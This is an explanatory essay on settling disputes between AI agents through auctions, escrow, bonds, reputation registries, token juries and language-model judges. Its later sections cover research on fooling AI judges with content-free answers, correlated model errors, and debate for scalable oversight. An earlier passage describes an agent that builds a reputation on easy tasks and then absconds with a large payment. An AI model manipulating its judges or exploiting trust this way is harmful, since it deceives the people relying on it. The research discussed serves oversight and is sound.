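The legal uncertainty may never matter for an $800 purchase, because the escrow company pays out once its software has checked the ruling, and neither side will hire a lawyer to recover a few hundred dollars. On a $500,000 order, the loser can afford to ask a judge whether it agreed to arbitrate. If the money is not in escrow and the loser's assets are abroad, the winner would also have to persuade a foreign court to enforce the ruling under the New York Convention. That court would have to accept a mandate signed months earlier by one party as an arbitration agreement, and a ruling perhaps signed by a program as an award.

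## Auctions, escrow, bonds and reputation

Parties who expect trouble collecting on a ruling can deposit money before they trade, which the loser will forfeit, or deal only with agents that have a good reputation to lose. If nobody has broken a promise and two parties want the same thing, they can bid for it.

### Bidding for a shared resource

Suppose the lab and the map-maker both want the only processor slot left tonight, which is worth $30 to the lab and $22 to the map-maker. In a second-price auction, each agent submits one sealed bid, and the higher bidder gets the slot and pays the other agent's bid. If both agents bid what the slot is worth to their principals, the lab wins and pays the supplier $22, which leaves it $8 better off.

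The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that neither agent can do better than bidding its true value. The lab's bid affects only whether it wins, because the price it pays is the map-maker's bid. If the lab bid $25, it would still pay $22, but if the map-maker bid $26, the lab would miss the chance to buy the slot for less than its value. If the lab bid $40, the result would change only when the map-maker bid between $30 and $40, and the lab would then pay more than the slot was worth. If the winner paid its own bid instead, the lab would want to bid just over $22 and would have to guess the map-maker's bid.

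Honesty has a price here, because the $22 must go to an outsider. If the two companies owned the slot jointly, they might want the winner to pay the loser. But the map-maker's bid would then set its own compensation, and if it guessed that the lab would bid about $30, it would bid $29 instead of $22 and collect $7 more. The supplier can also cheat by looking at the lab's bid and inventing a rival one at $29. To prevent this, all the bidders can first publish hashes of their bids and reveal the bids later, so that nobody can choose a bid after seeing another. (Each needs to add a long random number before hashing, or anyone could find the bid by trying every price.)

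A bid also depends on how much money the bidder has. If the lab's agent has only $20 left to spend, the map-maker wins, even though the slot is worth more to the lab. The lab can reasonably complain if the two companies had an equal claim to the slot before the auction.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests meeting this complaint by giving every user the same amount of a special currency. Users' agents would use it to bid for computing power, access to private datasets or priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed an "envy test" for a fair division, under which nobody should prefer someone else's goods and unspent money to their own.

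Suppose each company starts with 100 credits and, as before, the lab values the slot at 30 credits and the map-maker values it at 22. The lab pays 22 and has 78 left. It values the slot and the 78 credits at 108, so it would not swap with the map-maker, which still has 100. The map-maker values the lab's holding at 22 + 78 = 100, so it would gain nothing by swapping, and the division passes the test. The loser can also use its credits later on something it wants more. In one of the paper's examples, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation, and the one that gives way receives credits to spend on its user's other requests.

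Tomašev and colleagues concede that a more capable agent may still bid more effectively. Credits probably increase this advantage more than dollars would, because a credit is worth only what it will buy later. To know whether 22 credits is a high price, an agent has to forecast next week's demand, and a more capable agent should forecast better. The scheme also leaves out people who have no agent or do not want one bidding for them.

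An equal endowment is not obviously fair either. The lab ordered 600 hours and the map-maker 400, so the lab could argue for 60% of the credits. A company that registered ten agents as ten users would get ten endowments unless someone checked. Someone has to settle these entitlements before bidding starts. An auction also cannot determine whether the lab owes the map-maker for the 40 hours it has already used.

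### Holding the money until the work is done

When one agent pays another for work, whichever side performs first takes a risk. According to *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026), customers of most current AI agent services pay in advance and bear the loss if the agent fails. The paper proposes a settlement standard that puts the fee in escrow and releases it only after somebody has evaluated the work.

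Holding the fee in escrow is enough when the fee is all the customer can lose. It does little for a customer who pays an agent $20 to convert $5,000 into another currency, because the agent needs control of the $5,000 before anyone can judge the result. For such jobs, Hua and colleagues add an underwriter, who charges a premium, may require collateral from the agent's operator, and reimburses the customer after specified kinds of failure. If the agent has a 1% chance of losing the whole sum, the expected loss is $50, so the premium would have to exceed $50, more than twice the fee, unless the collateral covered part of the loss.

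The boundary between the two kinds of job is less clear than the standard implies. Hua and colleagues treat tax filing as a job in which only the fee is at risk, but they also note that a wrong return can lead to penalties and audits, which a refund of the fee would not cover. They have released the specification and tested it in a simulation, but a simulation can't show what real underwriters would charge.

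Other industries have long used financial guarantees. Construction companies post performance bonds, and traders put up margin with a clearing house. The people who run these schemes can estimate risk from years of claims, but nobody has a comparable record for AI agents.

### When a challenge pays

Escrow needs a rule for deciding when to release the money. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes assuming the work is good unless the buyer objects. Suppose the lab's agent hires a seller to label microscope images for $100. The lab pays the $100 into a smart contract, and the seller deposits a $50 stake before starting. After delivery, the lab has a fixed period in which to challenge the work. If it doesn't, the seller gets the payment and its stake back.

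To challenge, the lab must deposit a bond equal to the seller's stake. Software resolves the dispute if it can, and otherwise a panel of human experts or AI agents rules on it. The smart contract releases or confiscates the money accordingly. If somebody discovers an error after the period ends, the seller keeps the money but its reputation suffers.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* does not specify who receives a confiscated stake, and this affects whether anyone will bother to challenge. A developer in a forum thread on *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for registering agents, claims to have built a system called AgentChain in which the winner collects both bonds. Under that rule, suppose each bond is B, the panel is right with probability q, and checking the work costs c. Someone who checks a bad delivery and challenges it gains B with probability q and loses B with probability 1 − q. Leaving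 the $100 payment aside, the expected gain is

qB − (1 − q)B − c = (2q − 1)B − c.

With a bond of $50, a checking cost of $10 and a panel that is right 90% of the time, a challenger whose challenge is correct gains $30 on average. If the panel is right only 55% of the time, the challenger loses $5 on average. With this bond and checking cost, the panel has to be right more than 60% of the time for a correct challenge to make money from the bonds alone.

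The −$5 is a reason for the lab not to look for faults at all. Once it has found one, it has already spent the $10, so it can still expect to gain $5 by going ahead with the challenge.

An independent checker would face these same sums, but the lab could also recover its $100. That adds $90 to its expected gain with the better panel and $55 with the worse one, so the lab should challenge bad work in both cases. However, it may also challenge good work. A false claim succeeds with probability 1 − q. At q = 0.9, the lab would lose $30 on average by making one. At q = 0.55, it would gain $40 on average, because it would have a 45% chance of keeping the labels for free and taking the seller's stake.

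A larger bond discourages false claims. If a panel rules correctly with probability q, a false claim over a job with price P loses money on average only if the bond B exceeds (1 − q)P/(2q − 1). For the $100 job, that is $12.50 with the panel that is right 90% of the time and $450 with the one that is right 55% of the time. Few honest buyers would risk $450 over a $100 job on the less accurate panel. Bonds therefore can't replace competent judges, and a cheap panel may require a bond that most users cannot afford.

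### Who will do the checking

These figures assume that the delivery is bad, but the buyer usually has to pay for the check before it knows whether it is. Suppose 1% of deliveries are bad. An independent checker using the 90% panel would gain an average of $0.40 per delivery from the bonds and spend $10 on the check, for a loss of $9.60. The lab would lose slightly less, $8.70, because it would also receive refunds. Routine checking would break even for the lab only if about 8% of deliveries were bad, and for the independent checker only if 25% were.

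Penalties for bad work can fail when most work is good, because the buyer stops checking. Once the seller realises this, it has no reason to do the work properly.

The lab can reduce its costs by checking deliveries at random. Suppose the seller can save $26 by submitting made-up labels. If the lab checks a delivery and challenges it before the better panel, cheating costs the seller an average of $130 in lost payment and bonds. A 20% chance of a check is enough to cancel the $26 gain, and it costs the lab only $2 per delivery. But the lab still loses money on each check when most sellers are honest, so it will be tempted to skip checks. It would have to commit to them in advance, for instance by letting a program select the deliveries and pay the checker.

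Another remedy is to plant errors. The proposed design for TrueBit, a blockchain system for outsourced computation, included deliberate errors and a large prize for whoever found them. If 10% of the lab's deliveries contained a planted error with a $150 prize, a checker would earn $15 per delivery on average and spend $10 on checking. The prizes give people a reason to check, but someone has to fund them, so checking costs no less overall.

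*Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends making checks cheaper by dividing a job until software can test each part. If a test cost 10 cents instead of $10, the lab would profit from testing everything even with a 1% failure rate. Tomašev and colleagues also want mandatory checks for financial transactions and health data, because sellers that compete on speed and price will otherwise leave them out. They worry that reliable work could become too expensive for poorer users, who would accept unchecked results instead. Either approach would be hard to apply to image labelling, since a program that could reliably test the labels could probably have produced them.

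### Reputation as enforcement

A seller may behave well without deposits or inspections if it expects that cheating would lose it future business. This incentive is easy to create with repeat customers, but an agent on an open network may never meet the same buyer twice. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) analyses the same problem among medieval merchants and argues that private judges could solve it without the power to seize property.

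In Milgrom and colleagues' model, a merchant can pay the judge a small fee before each trade to find out whether the other merchant has an unpaid judgment. Only a merchant who has made this inquiry can complain to the judge if he is then cheated. The judge awards damages and records whether the cheat pays. If the cheat refuses, later partners who inquire will no longer trade honestly with him. Merchants therefore have a reason to pay for the inquiry, since it gives them the right to complain, and cheats have a reason to pay their judgments, since later partners may inquire. Milgrom and colleagues emphasise that the system has to make it worthwhile for individuals to gather information, give evidence and punish offenders, even though each is a burden.

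Reputation deters cheating when a seller would lose more in future trade than it could gain by cheating. Suppose a seller earns v from each honest trade and values a trade in the next period at δ times one today. If cheating ends its career, it loses δv + δ²v + δ³v + ..., or δv/(1 − δ). With v = $2 and δ = 0.95, the loss is $38, so the seller will cheat only if it can gain more than that. The loss is $198 at δ = 0.99 and $8 at δ = 0.8. The same limit applies to damages. If the lab owes the map-maker $80 for 40 hours and expects only $38 of future benefit from a good name, it will refuse to pay.

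Historians dispute the medieval example. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) conclude that economic history does not support the view that private institutions successfully replaced public authorities, at the Champagne fairs or elsewhere. An article on Naked Capitalism (2015) says the fairs had a dedicated public court and no private judges. The International Center for Law & Economics, in its review of the 1990 paper, also mentions doubts that medieval Europe had a uniform merchants' code. The model's logic doesn't depend on the history, but without the medieval example the model loses its best-known evidence that reputation alone can enforce agreements.

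The model also assumes that a merchant keeps the same name. A thirteenth-century trader could move to another town, but an AI agent's operator can create a new cryptographic key in a fraction of a second. If buyers trust the new key as much as they trusted the old one, the $38 penalty for cheating shrinks to the cost of creating the key.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied one defence against sellers who cheat and return under a new name: treating all newcomers badly until they have "paid their dues". If a new seller earned nothing on its first ten trades, starting again would cost it about $15, so buyers could trust an established seller whenever it would gain less than that by cheating. Honest newcomers would also lose the $15. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large market where players sometimes make mistakes and can change their names,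 no other arrangement sustains significantly more cooperation. A market could charge an entry fee instead, but that would exclude sellers who expect to earn little.

This result weakens two of Xu's proposals. The first is to record an agent's misconduct in permanent negative credentials, but these attach to a key that the operator can abandon. A buyer can therefore rely only on positive credentials, which a cheat would want to keep. The second is to let an agent without assets borrow against its reputation, which would be damaged if it defaulted. But a lender can't sell a defaulter's reputation, so it should lend no more than the borrower would lose by abandoning its name.

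Even a genuine reputation may be worth less than an agent could gain by cheating. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an agent can build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. It could then take a $500 job and disappear, losing only the $38 its reputation is worth. The paper suggests limiting the value of transactions for agents with little trust. *AgentValve* (2026) similarly proposes that buyers limit how much they will risk on the agents they know. If honest agents have set limits totaling $50 for a cheat and its fake partners, creating a thousand more fakes doesn't raise the amount at risk.

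### The ERC-8004 registries

Anyone can now inspect a working public reputation system for AI agents. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public blockchain registries in August 2025: one for agents' identities, one for feedback from their clients, and one for independent checks of their work. The identity and feedback registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registry entry on Ethereum and two other blockchains up to 13 May 2026, and found no working registry for independent checks on any of the three blockchains.

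| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged reviews are gone | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

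Most of the registered agents are therefore placeholders, and most of the reviewers are suspect. To identify coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues looked for accounts that had received their first funds from a common source. This is indirect evidence, because two strangers might both have bought their first coins through the same exchange. But many of the flagged groups also left the same scores and labels on one agent after another, which suggests that they were automated. On Ethereum, the flagged reviews raised scores by a median of 11 points among agents that also had other reviews, while on BNB Smart Chain they lowered scores by about 9.

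The registry lets any account review an agent except those of its owner and authorised operators, so an owner can easily fake a score by opening another account. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain came with no proof of payment and no link to a task. Reviewers also use incompatible scales, so a "review" score of 4 might be out of 5 or out of 100. One extreme value can distort a simple average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

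The standard's designers did not intend buyers to rely on that average. They warn users to choose which reviewers to count and expect other services to calculate better scores. But as Xiong and colleagues point out, those services would still draw on feedback that is easy to fake, and nobody has yet built the expected system for rating the reviewers.

The original 2025 draft was stricter because a client could leave feedback only with the seller's authorisation, given when the seller accepted the client's task. That would have blocked hostile reviews from strangers, but not a seller's reviews of itself through accounts it had authorised. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence of a real transaction, using medians instead of averages, and limiting the influence of accounts with a common funder. Proof of payment alone would not be enough, because a seller could pay itself from a second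 account and lose only a small fee.

So far there has been little money to steal. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received $0.70. That is still 259 times the cost of faking a score, but the study did not establish whether any buyer had lost money by trusting a faked score.

### Card chargebacks

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard run a private dispute system that uses deposits and reputation. A buyer who never received a purchase complains to the bank that issued the card. The bank usually credits the buyer provisionally and takes the money back through the merchant's bank, which deducts it from the merchant's account. The merchant can accept this reversal, called a chargeback, or send evidence such as a delivery receipt. If the two banks still disagree, the network can decide, and the losing bank pays a fee that may be hundreds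 of dollars, so few disputes over ordinary purchases are worth taking to the network.

Merchants comply because they agreed to these rules in order to accept cards and because their banks handle the money. A bank can hold back part of a risky merchant's income as a reserve, which works like a bond. Merchants with too many chargebacks pay penalties and may lose the right to take cards. Because banks check merchants' identities, a banned merchant can't return as easily as an agent can with a new key.

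The buyer, by contrast, posts no bond. If rulings are right 90% of the time, a false complaint about a $100 purchase earns the buyer $10 on average, although a bank may close the account of someone who complains too often. This favours buyers, but a matching bond would prevent people with no spare money from bringing honest claims.

Purchases by AI agents don't fit the usual grounds for a complaint. If an agent pays by card for a hotel in the wrong Portland, nobody has stolen the card, and the hotel is as the merchant described it. According to the payments news site The Paypers, the dispute software company Chargebacks911 argues that the present rules assume a human decided to buy. Its technology chief adds that fraud detectors look for human habits, so an agent's methodical behaviour makes it harder to tell good transactions from bad ones. The company recommends recording, when the user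 delegates the task, what the agent may buy, and logging the agent's actions throughout the purchase. It sells a product that does this, but a bank would need some such record to decide whether the agent had exceeded its instructions.

American Express has committed to covering erroneous purchases made by registered agents on its network, The Paypers reports. Users get their money back without having to prove that the merchant did anything wrong. That could make users careless about their instructions, and someone still has to distinguish an agent's error from a user's change of mind.

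Card payments are also too expensive for the smallest transactions. Xu puts a processor's minimum fee at about $0.30, which is 300 times the $0.001 that one agent might pay another for an answer. Agents can pay such sums in stablecoins, but those payments are usually final, so the agents' principals would have to put the money in escrow and agree on a third party to hear complaints.

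## Juries of token-holders and language models as judges

A third party that hears complaints about small payments has to be cheap and quick, and neither side should control it. It could be a jury of people who own a particular cryptocurrency token and earn money by voting on cases, or one or more language models. Either can read an agreement and judge what it required, which a smart contract can't do. Allen, Lane and Poblet (2020), in *The Governance of Blockchain Dispute Resolution*, explain that coded contracts still lead to disputes because a program applies only the rules the parties wrote in advance, and they rarely foresee everything that might go wrong. Code makes a contract cheaper to enforce but can make it more expensive to negotiate, because the parties have to define every outcome precisely.

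### How the juries vote

Suppose the map-maker and the seller of the 4,000 street names had agreed to use Kleros, Ast's jury service, instead of a panel under *ADRP*. A smart contract holds the $800. People who want to be jurors deposit Kleros's token in a "court" for a subject such as translation. When the map-maker files its claim and pays the jurors' fees, a program draws three jurors at random from that court. People who deposit more are more likely to be drawn. The jurors read the order and the evidence and vote, and the smart contract pays the side that gets the majority.

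The loser can appeal by paying for a jury of seven, and then one of fifteen, since each new jury has twice as many seats as the last, plus one. After the last appeal, jurors who voted for the final winner share the fees and some of the tokens deposited by jurors who voted the other way.

UMA, a rival service, lets all holders of its token vote on every dispute. Its best-known customer is Polymarket, a site where people bet on yes-or-no questions about world events. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, and the answer stands unless someone else challenges it before a deadline. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) describes a case that went to a vote after two proposals and two challenges. CTech, an Israeli business news site, reports that voting lasts 48 to 72 hours and that each holder's vote counts in proportion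 to their deposited tokens. Ballots stay secret until voting ends, according to DL News, and holders who voted with the minority pay a penalty. UMA has no larger jury to hear an appeal.

### Predicting the majority

Both services reward agreement because they have no answer key to check votes against. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that people who can't communicate often coordinate on an obvious choice. When he asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York, many picked the information booth at Grand Central Station. If the truth is the most obvious answer, jurors who only want to match each other will vote for it.

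Rewarding jurors for matching the majority becomes a problem when the truth isn't obvious. Suppose a juror gains $10 if she votes with the majority and loses $10 otherwise. She is a mapmaker and knows that the seller's spelling system is a normal choice, but she thinks there is a 70% chance that most jurors will side with the buyer. Voting for the seller is worth 0.3 × $10 − 0.7 × $10 = −$4 to her on average, while voting for the buyer is worth +$4, so she has a financial reason to ignore her expertise.

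A juror who cares only about money votes for whichever side she thinks is more likely to win the vote, however large the reward and penalty are. Her own opinion matters only as a clue to what the other jurors think. She also has little reason to spend an hour on the evidence unless she expects them to do the same.

The reward therefore works well for a question such as whether a file arrived, because each juror expects the others to see the same thing. It works less well for deciding whether "overnight" extends to eight in the morning. Many jurors will vote honestly on such questions anyway, but the payments don't give them a reason to.

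### A bribe that the briber never pays

In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, described a way to exploit these rewards that he called the "p + epsilon" attack. Suppose the map-maker knows that its claim is bad. It sets up a smart contract that promises $21 to any juror who votes for the buyer and ends up in the minority. The $21 covers the $10 the juror would lose and the $10 she would have earned, plus $1 extra. (In Buterin's version there was no deposit to lose, so the bribe was the reward, P, plus a small amount, epsilon.)

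| The other two jurors | She votes for the seller | She votes for the buyer, without the bribe | She votes for the buyer, with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vote for the seller | +$10 | −$10 | +$11 |
| Split | +$10 | +$10 | +$10 |
| Both vote for the buyer | −$10 | +$10 | +$10 |

With the bribe on offer, a juror never earns less by voting for the buyer than by voting for the seller, and usually earns more. If all three jurors vote for the buyer for this reason, nobody is in the minority, so the map-maker collects $800 and pays no bribes. If the attack fails, at most one juror voted for the buyer, so the map-maker owes at most $21 in bribes.

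Appeals make the attack riskier. On a jury of fifteen, as many as seven jurors could accept the bribe and be outvoted, which would cost the map-maker $147. The seller can also offer its own bribe, and jurors may refuse on principle or worry that a corrupt ruling will reduce the value of their tokens. But a juror who owns a tiny fraction of the tokens bears little of that loss. Secret ballots offer limited protection, because the smart contract can pay after the votes become public.

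### UMA's rulings on Polymarket

A voter who has bet on the result has a financial reason to vote for that result, even without a bribe. Polymarket's disputes provide the best public evidence about this problem, because the sums are large and the votes are recorded on a blockchain.

In March 2025, bettors had bet $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reports that the market's estimate of "Yes" rose from 9% to 100% in about a day, although the two governments had not officially agreed to a deal. At the time, anyone could propose a result by posting a $750 bond. UMA's token-holders settled the dispute as "Yes", and according to Crypto Valley Journal, a single actor had 25% of the voting power. That is less than a majority, but holders are penalized for voting with the minority, so they have a reason to join the side they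 expect to win. A large holder whose views are known can therefore have more influence than its own tokens provide.

In a market of about $200 million, bettors wagered on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. In late June he wore an outfit that the BBC and others called a suit. Somebody proposed "Yes", others challenged it, and UMA's token-holders ruled "No". The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that bettors alleged manipulation after the "Yes" and again after the "No". A prominent bettor quoted in *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds* argued that the penalties make holders vote with the perceived majority rather than on the facts.

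That explanation is plausible here, because UMA had settled the same question as "No" in May, when Zelensky wore a similar outfit. A holder who remembered the earlier ruling would have expected other holders to follow it. Courts follow precedent too, but unlike UMA's holders, they have to explain why the new case resembles the old one.

The disputes got bigger in 2026. One contract, with more than $60 million in trading, asked whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. It sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale on 1 June. People could still disagree about whether a sale counted if nobody could confirm it in time. Polymarket published a bulletin noting that no statement, blockchain data or consensus of credible reporting had confirmed the sale before the deadline. "Yes" was trading below one cent while UMA's holders were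 still voting. An official bulletin like this probably affects the vote even if holders find it unpersuasive, because each knows the others have read it.

Polymarket traders later disputed whether the United States and Iran had reached a permanent peace deal. The rules required the two countries to agree that military hostilities had ended or would permanently cease. Their interim agreement reopened the Strait of Hormuz for 60 days while they negotiated a final one. Trading on whether and when they would reach a permanent deal had passed $345 million by 15 June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Two days later, 99% of the voting power had backed "Yes" (The Block, 2026, *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*), and the market was settled that way. The losers objected that the deal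 was temporary and was not signed until 17 June, after the deadline.

A 99 percent margin is surprising for a question with a serious argument on each side, and it is weak evidence that the ruling was right. The case for "Yes" may have been much stronger than the losers admit, but holders who are trying to match each other will also produce a lopsided vote once they can guess which side is ahead.

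### Who the voters are

Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, examined a year of UMA votes on Polymarket disputes and found that at least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the result in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets had more than half the votes. Ámbito's *El acuerdo entre EEUU e Irán dejó en suspenso millones de dólares* cites a Bloomberg analysis that found nine wallets controlled over half the tokens used in such votes.

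None of these figures shows that conflicts of interest changed a result. A foundation that oversees UMA told the Journal it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. Polymarket pointed out that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote. One voter, who used the name Scout, defended betting on the disputes he helped decide. He claimed that voters without a bet spent "five minutes max" on research, while those with money at stake had a reason to study the case. He may be right about the effort, but a voter who has already bet has a reason to look only for arguments that support the bet.

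UMA doesn't require token-holders with money on the outcome to withdraw, as a judge or arbitrator normally would have to. One bettor who lost $567 on whether Israel and Hezbollah would agree to a ceasefire complained to the token-holders, but without success against a majority of 87%. Polymarket's terms disclaim responsibility for disputes, but the company issues clarifications and has occasionally overruled UMA. So a bettor can't be sure whether the token-holders or the company will make the final decision.

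Polymarket's own staff resolved disputes until early 2022, when the company settled with an American regulator and handed the job to UMA. The Journal also suggests a legal reason for the change: having a scattered group of voters decide disputes supported Polymarket's argument that it was an offshore platform outside US rules.

UMA can also settle a market wrongly when nobody votes. In July 2025 a baseball market paid out on the wrong team, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute*. UMA blamed a technical glitch and the lack of a challenge, and promised refunds. When people do object, payouts can be delayed for days. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026) describes a contract with more than $115 million in bets that remained unpaid while traders argued over whether Iran's supreme leader was "out" by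 28 February.

More than 1,150 Polymarket bets had led to disputes by the time of the Journal's investigation in 2026, more than in all of 2025. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that Polymarket's new contracts can take results from UMA, from Chainlink, which supplies data to blockchains, or from other sources. The company tentatively plans to use them for new markets from 2 November 2026. A data feed can settle a bet on the price of bitcoin without a vote, but not a bet on whether a peace deal is permanent.

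UMA's process would also be a poor fit for most deals between AI agents. The lab and the map-maker were arguing over $480, less than the $750 bond in the minerals case, and they would have waited at least two days for an answer.

### Five judges and one mistake

People use juries partly because several judges should make fewer mistakes than one. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics in 1785. Suppose five jurors vote independently and each is right 80% of the time. The chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The chance for exactly four is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 41%, and for exactly three it is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20%. The majority is therefore right about 94% of the time.

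This improvement depends on jurors making different mistakes. If all five always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, just like a single juror. Real juries will usually fall somewhere in between. For example, suppose 15% of cases mislead every juror, and each juror is right 94% of the time on the rest. Each juror's overall accuracy is still 80%, but the majority is right only about 85% of the time. Adding more jurors would barely help, because they would all be wrong in the misleading cases.

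Majority voting also lowers accuracy when jurors are usually wrong. If each of five jurors is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

Token juries weaken jurors' independence in two ways. They pay jurors to predict each other's votes, and UMA's vote weighting lets the ten largest wallets decide most disputes if they agree. A panel of language models has no financial reason to conform unless somebody builds one in, but the models may still reach similar judgments because their developers trained them on much of the same text.

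*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had guessed at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Using five leading models from five developers as judges may therefore add much less accuracy than Condorcet's formula suggests. A dispute between a buyer and a seller often has only two possible answers, in which case two judges who are both wrong must agree.

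Similarity between models can also favour one party. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. If the seller's agent and the judge run on similar models, the judge might rate the seller's written argument higher for that reason alone. The parties could reduce this risk by choosing judges unrelated to either agent, but each would first have to disclose which model it uses.

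A model that judges a dispute must read evidence written by people who want to influence it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) showed that several leading models could mark answers with no real content as correct, even when given the right answer for comparison. Training on examples of this trick made a model much more resistant to it. But once a trick fools a widely used model, people can reuse it in every case that model judges, while they would have to deceive each human juror separately.

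### GenLayer and the Internet Court

GenLayer's system combines a jury with language models. The blockchain selects a group of validators, each a computer that its operator has connected to a language model. One validator proposes a ruling and the others vote on whether to accept it. A party that disagrees can pay for an appeal to a larger group.

As with juries, the benefit of adding validators depends on how independent their judgments are. Operators can choose different models, but they may all choose the same cheap one. Validators that see a proposed ruling before voting may also be less independent than jurors who reach their own conclusions first.

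In July 2026 a group of 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched Internet Court, an open standard for deals between AI agents. The Sociable (2026), which discloses a business link to a client mentioned in its article, lists the cryptocurrency exchange OKX and Matter Labs among the members. The standard connects existing systems for finding and identifying an agent, negotiating, paying into escrow and doing the work. If the agents disagree, they can take the dispute to GenLayer, Kleros or UMA.

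Internet Court therefore provides more than one kind of court. A panel of language models, a random jury and a vote weighted by wealth could reach different results in the same case, so the parties should choose between them in the original deal. Otherwise each side will argue for the one it expects to rule in its favor.

The Sociable's article does not give the number of disputes decided. Its example of an agent already using part of the technology is Osobot, whose backers say it has written software, run a newsroom and judged hackathons. That is some evidence that agents can use the accounts and payments, but not that the losing side in a commercial dispute would consider the ruling fair.

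### The AAA's AI arbitrator

The AAA took a more cautious approach in November 2025, when it introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) calls it the first system from a major arbitration body that generates awards. It handles only two-party, documents-only cases in which both sides have agreed to use it, so nobody has to decide whether a witness is telling the truth.

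The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. The system summarises the parties' written arguments, and each party can comment on the summary before the system drafts an award. A human arbitrator then checks the reasoning and changes the result if necessary.

Losing parties often complain that the decider never understood their case. The summary step addresses this complaint and lets parties correct a misreading before it affects the award, which neither Kleros nor UMA does in the same way. Because a human arbitrator finalises the award, the winner should also have less trouble persuading a court to enforce it.

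The protection from human review depends on how carefully the arbitrator does it. An arbitrator who rereads all the documents will catch more errors but save the parties less money, while one who reads only the draft may miss an error if it is well written. Training on past awards should make the system's decisions resemble those of human arbitrators, including any bad habits. Mayer Brown regards the outcome as uncertain. Even if the system works well for builders, paying a person to review each award would be too expensive for an agent's claim over a few dollars.

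### Debate and the search for a crux

A judge, human or machine, may know less about a technical question than the experts who disagree about it. AI safety researchers study this problem because people will need to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, on the theory that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

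In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a more cooperative procedure. They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models had given different answers, one of them right. In a debate, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In the cooperative procedure, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step that caused their disagreement. After each turn, a model could keep its answer or adopt the other's, and they stopped when they agreed. A much weaker model then read the exchange and chose an answer.

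| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge without help | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge after a joint search for the crux | 62.1% |
| Better of the two models, without a judge | 64.6% |

One of the two answers was always right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%, and debate did no better than that. The joint search did much better than debate, but slightly worse than trusting the stronger model. However, the parties to a real dispute may not know which model is stronger.

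The joint search's advantage over debate was much larger for one pair of models than for the other. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the joint search scored 67.6% and debate 46.3%. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the scores were 56.5% and 52.2%, and reading two independent arguments scored higher than both, at 59.3%. The joint search's advantage also depended on a weak judge. With stronger judges, debate scored about three percentage points higher.

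The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. Since the judge was right only 62.1% of the time and almost always accepted what the models had agreed on, more than a third of the agreements must have been wrong. Jiang and colleagues call these "agreement traps". In a commercial dispute, one would be hard to spot because two experts who started on opposite sides and ended up agreeing look convincing.

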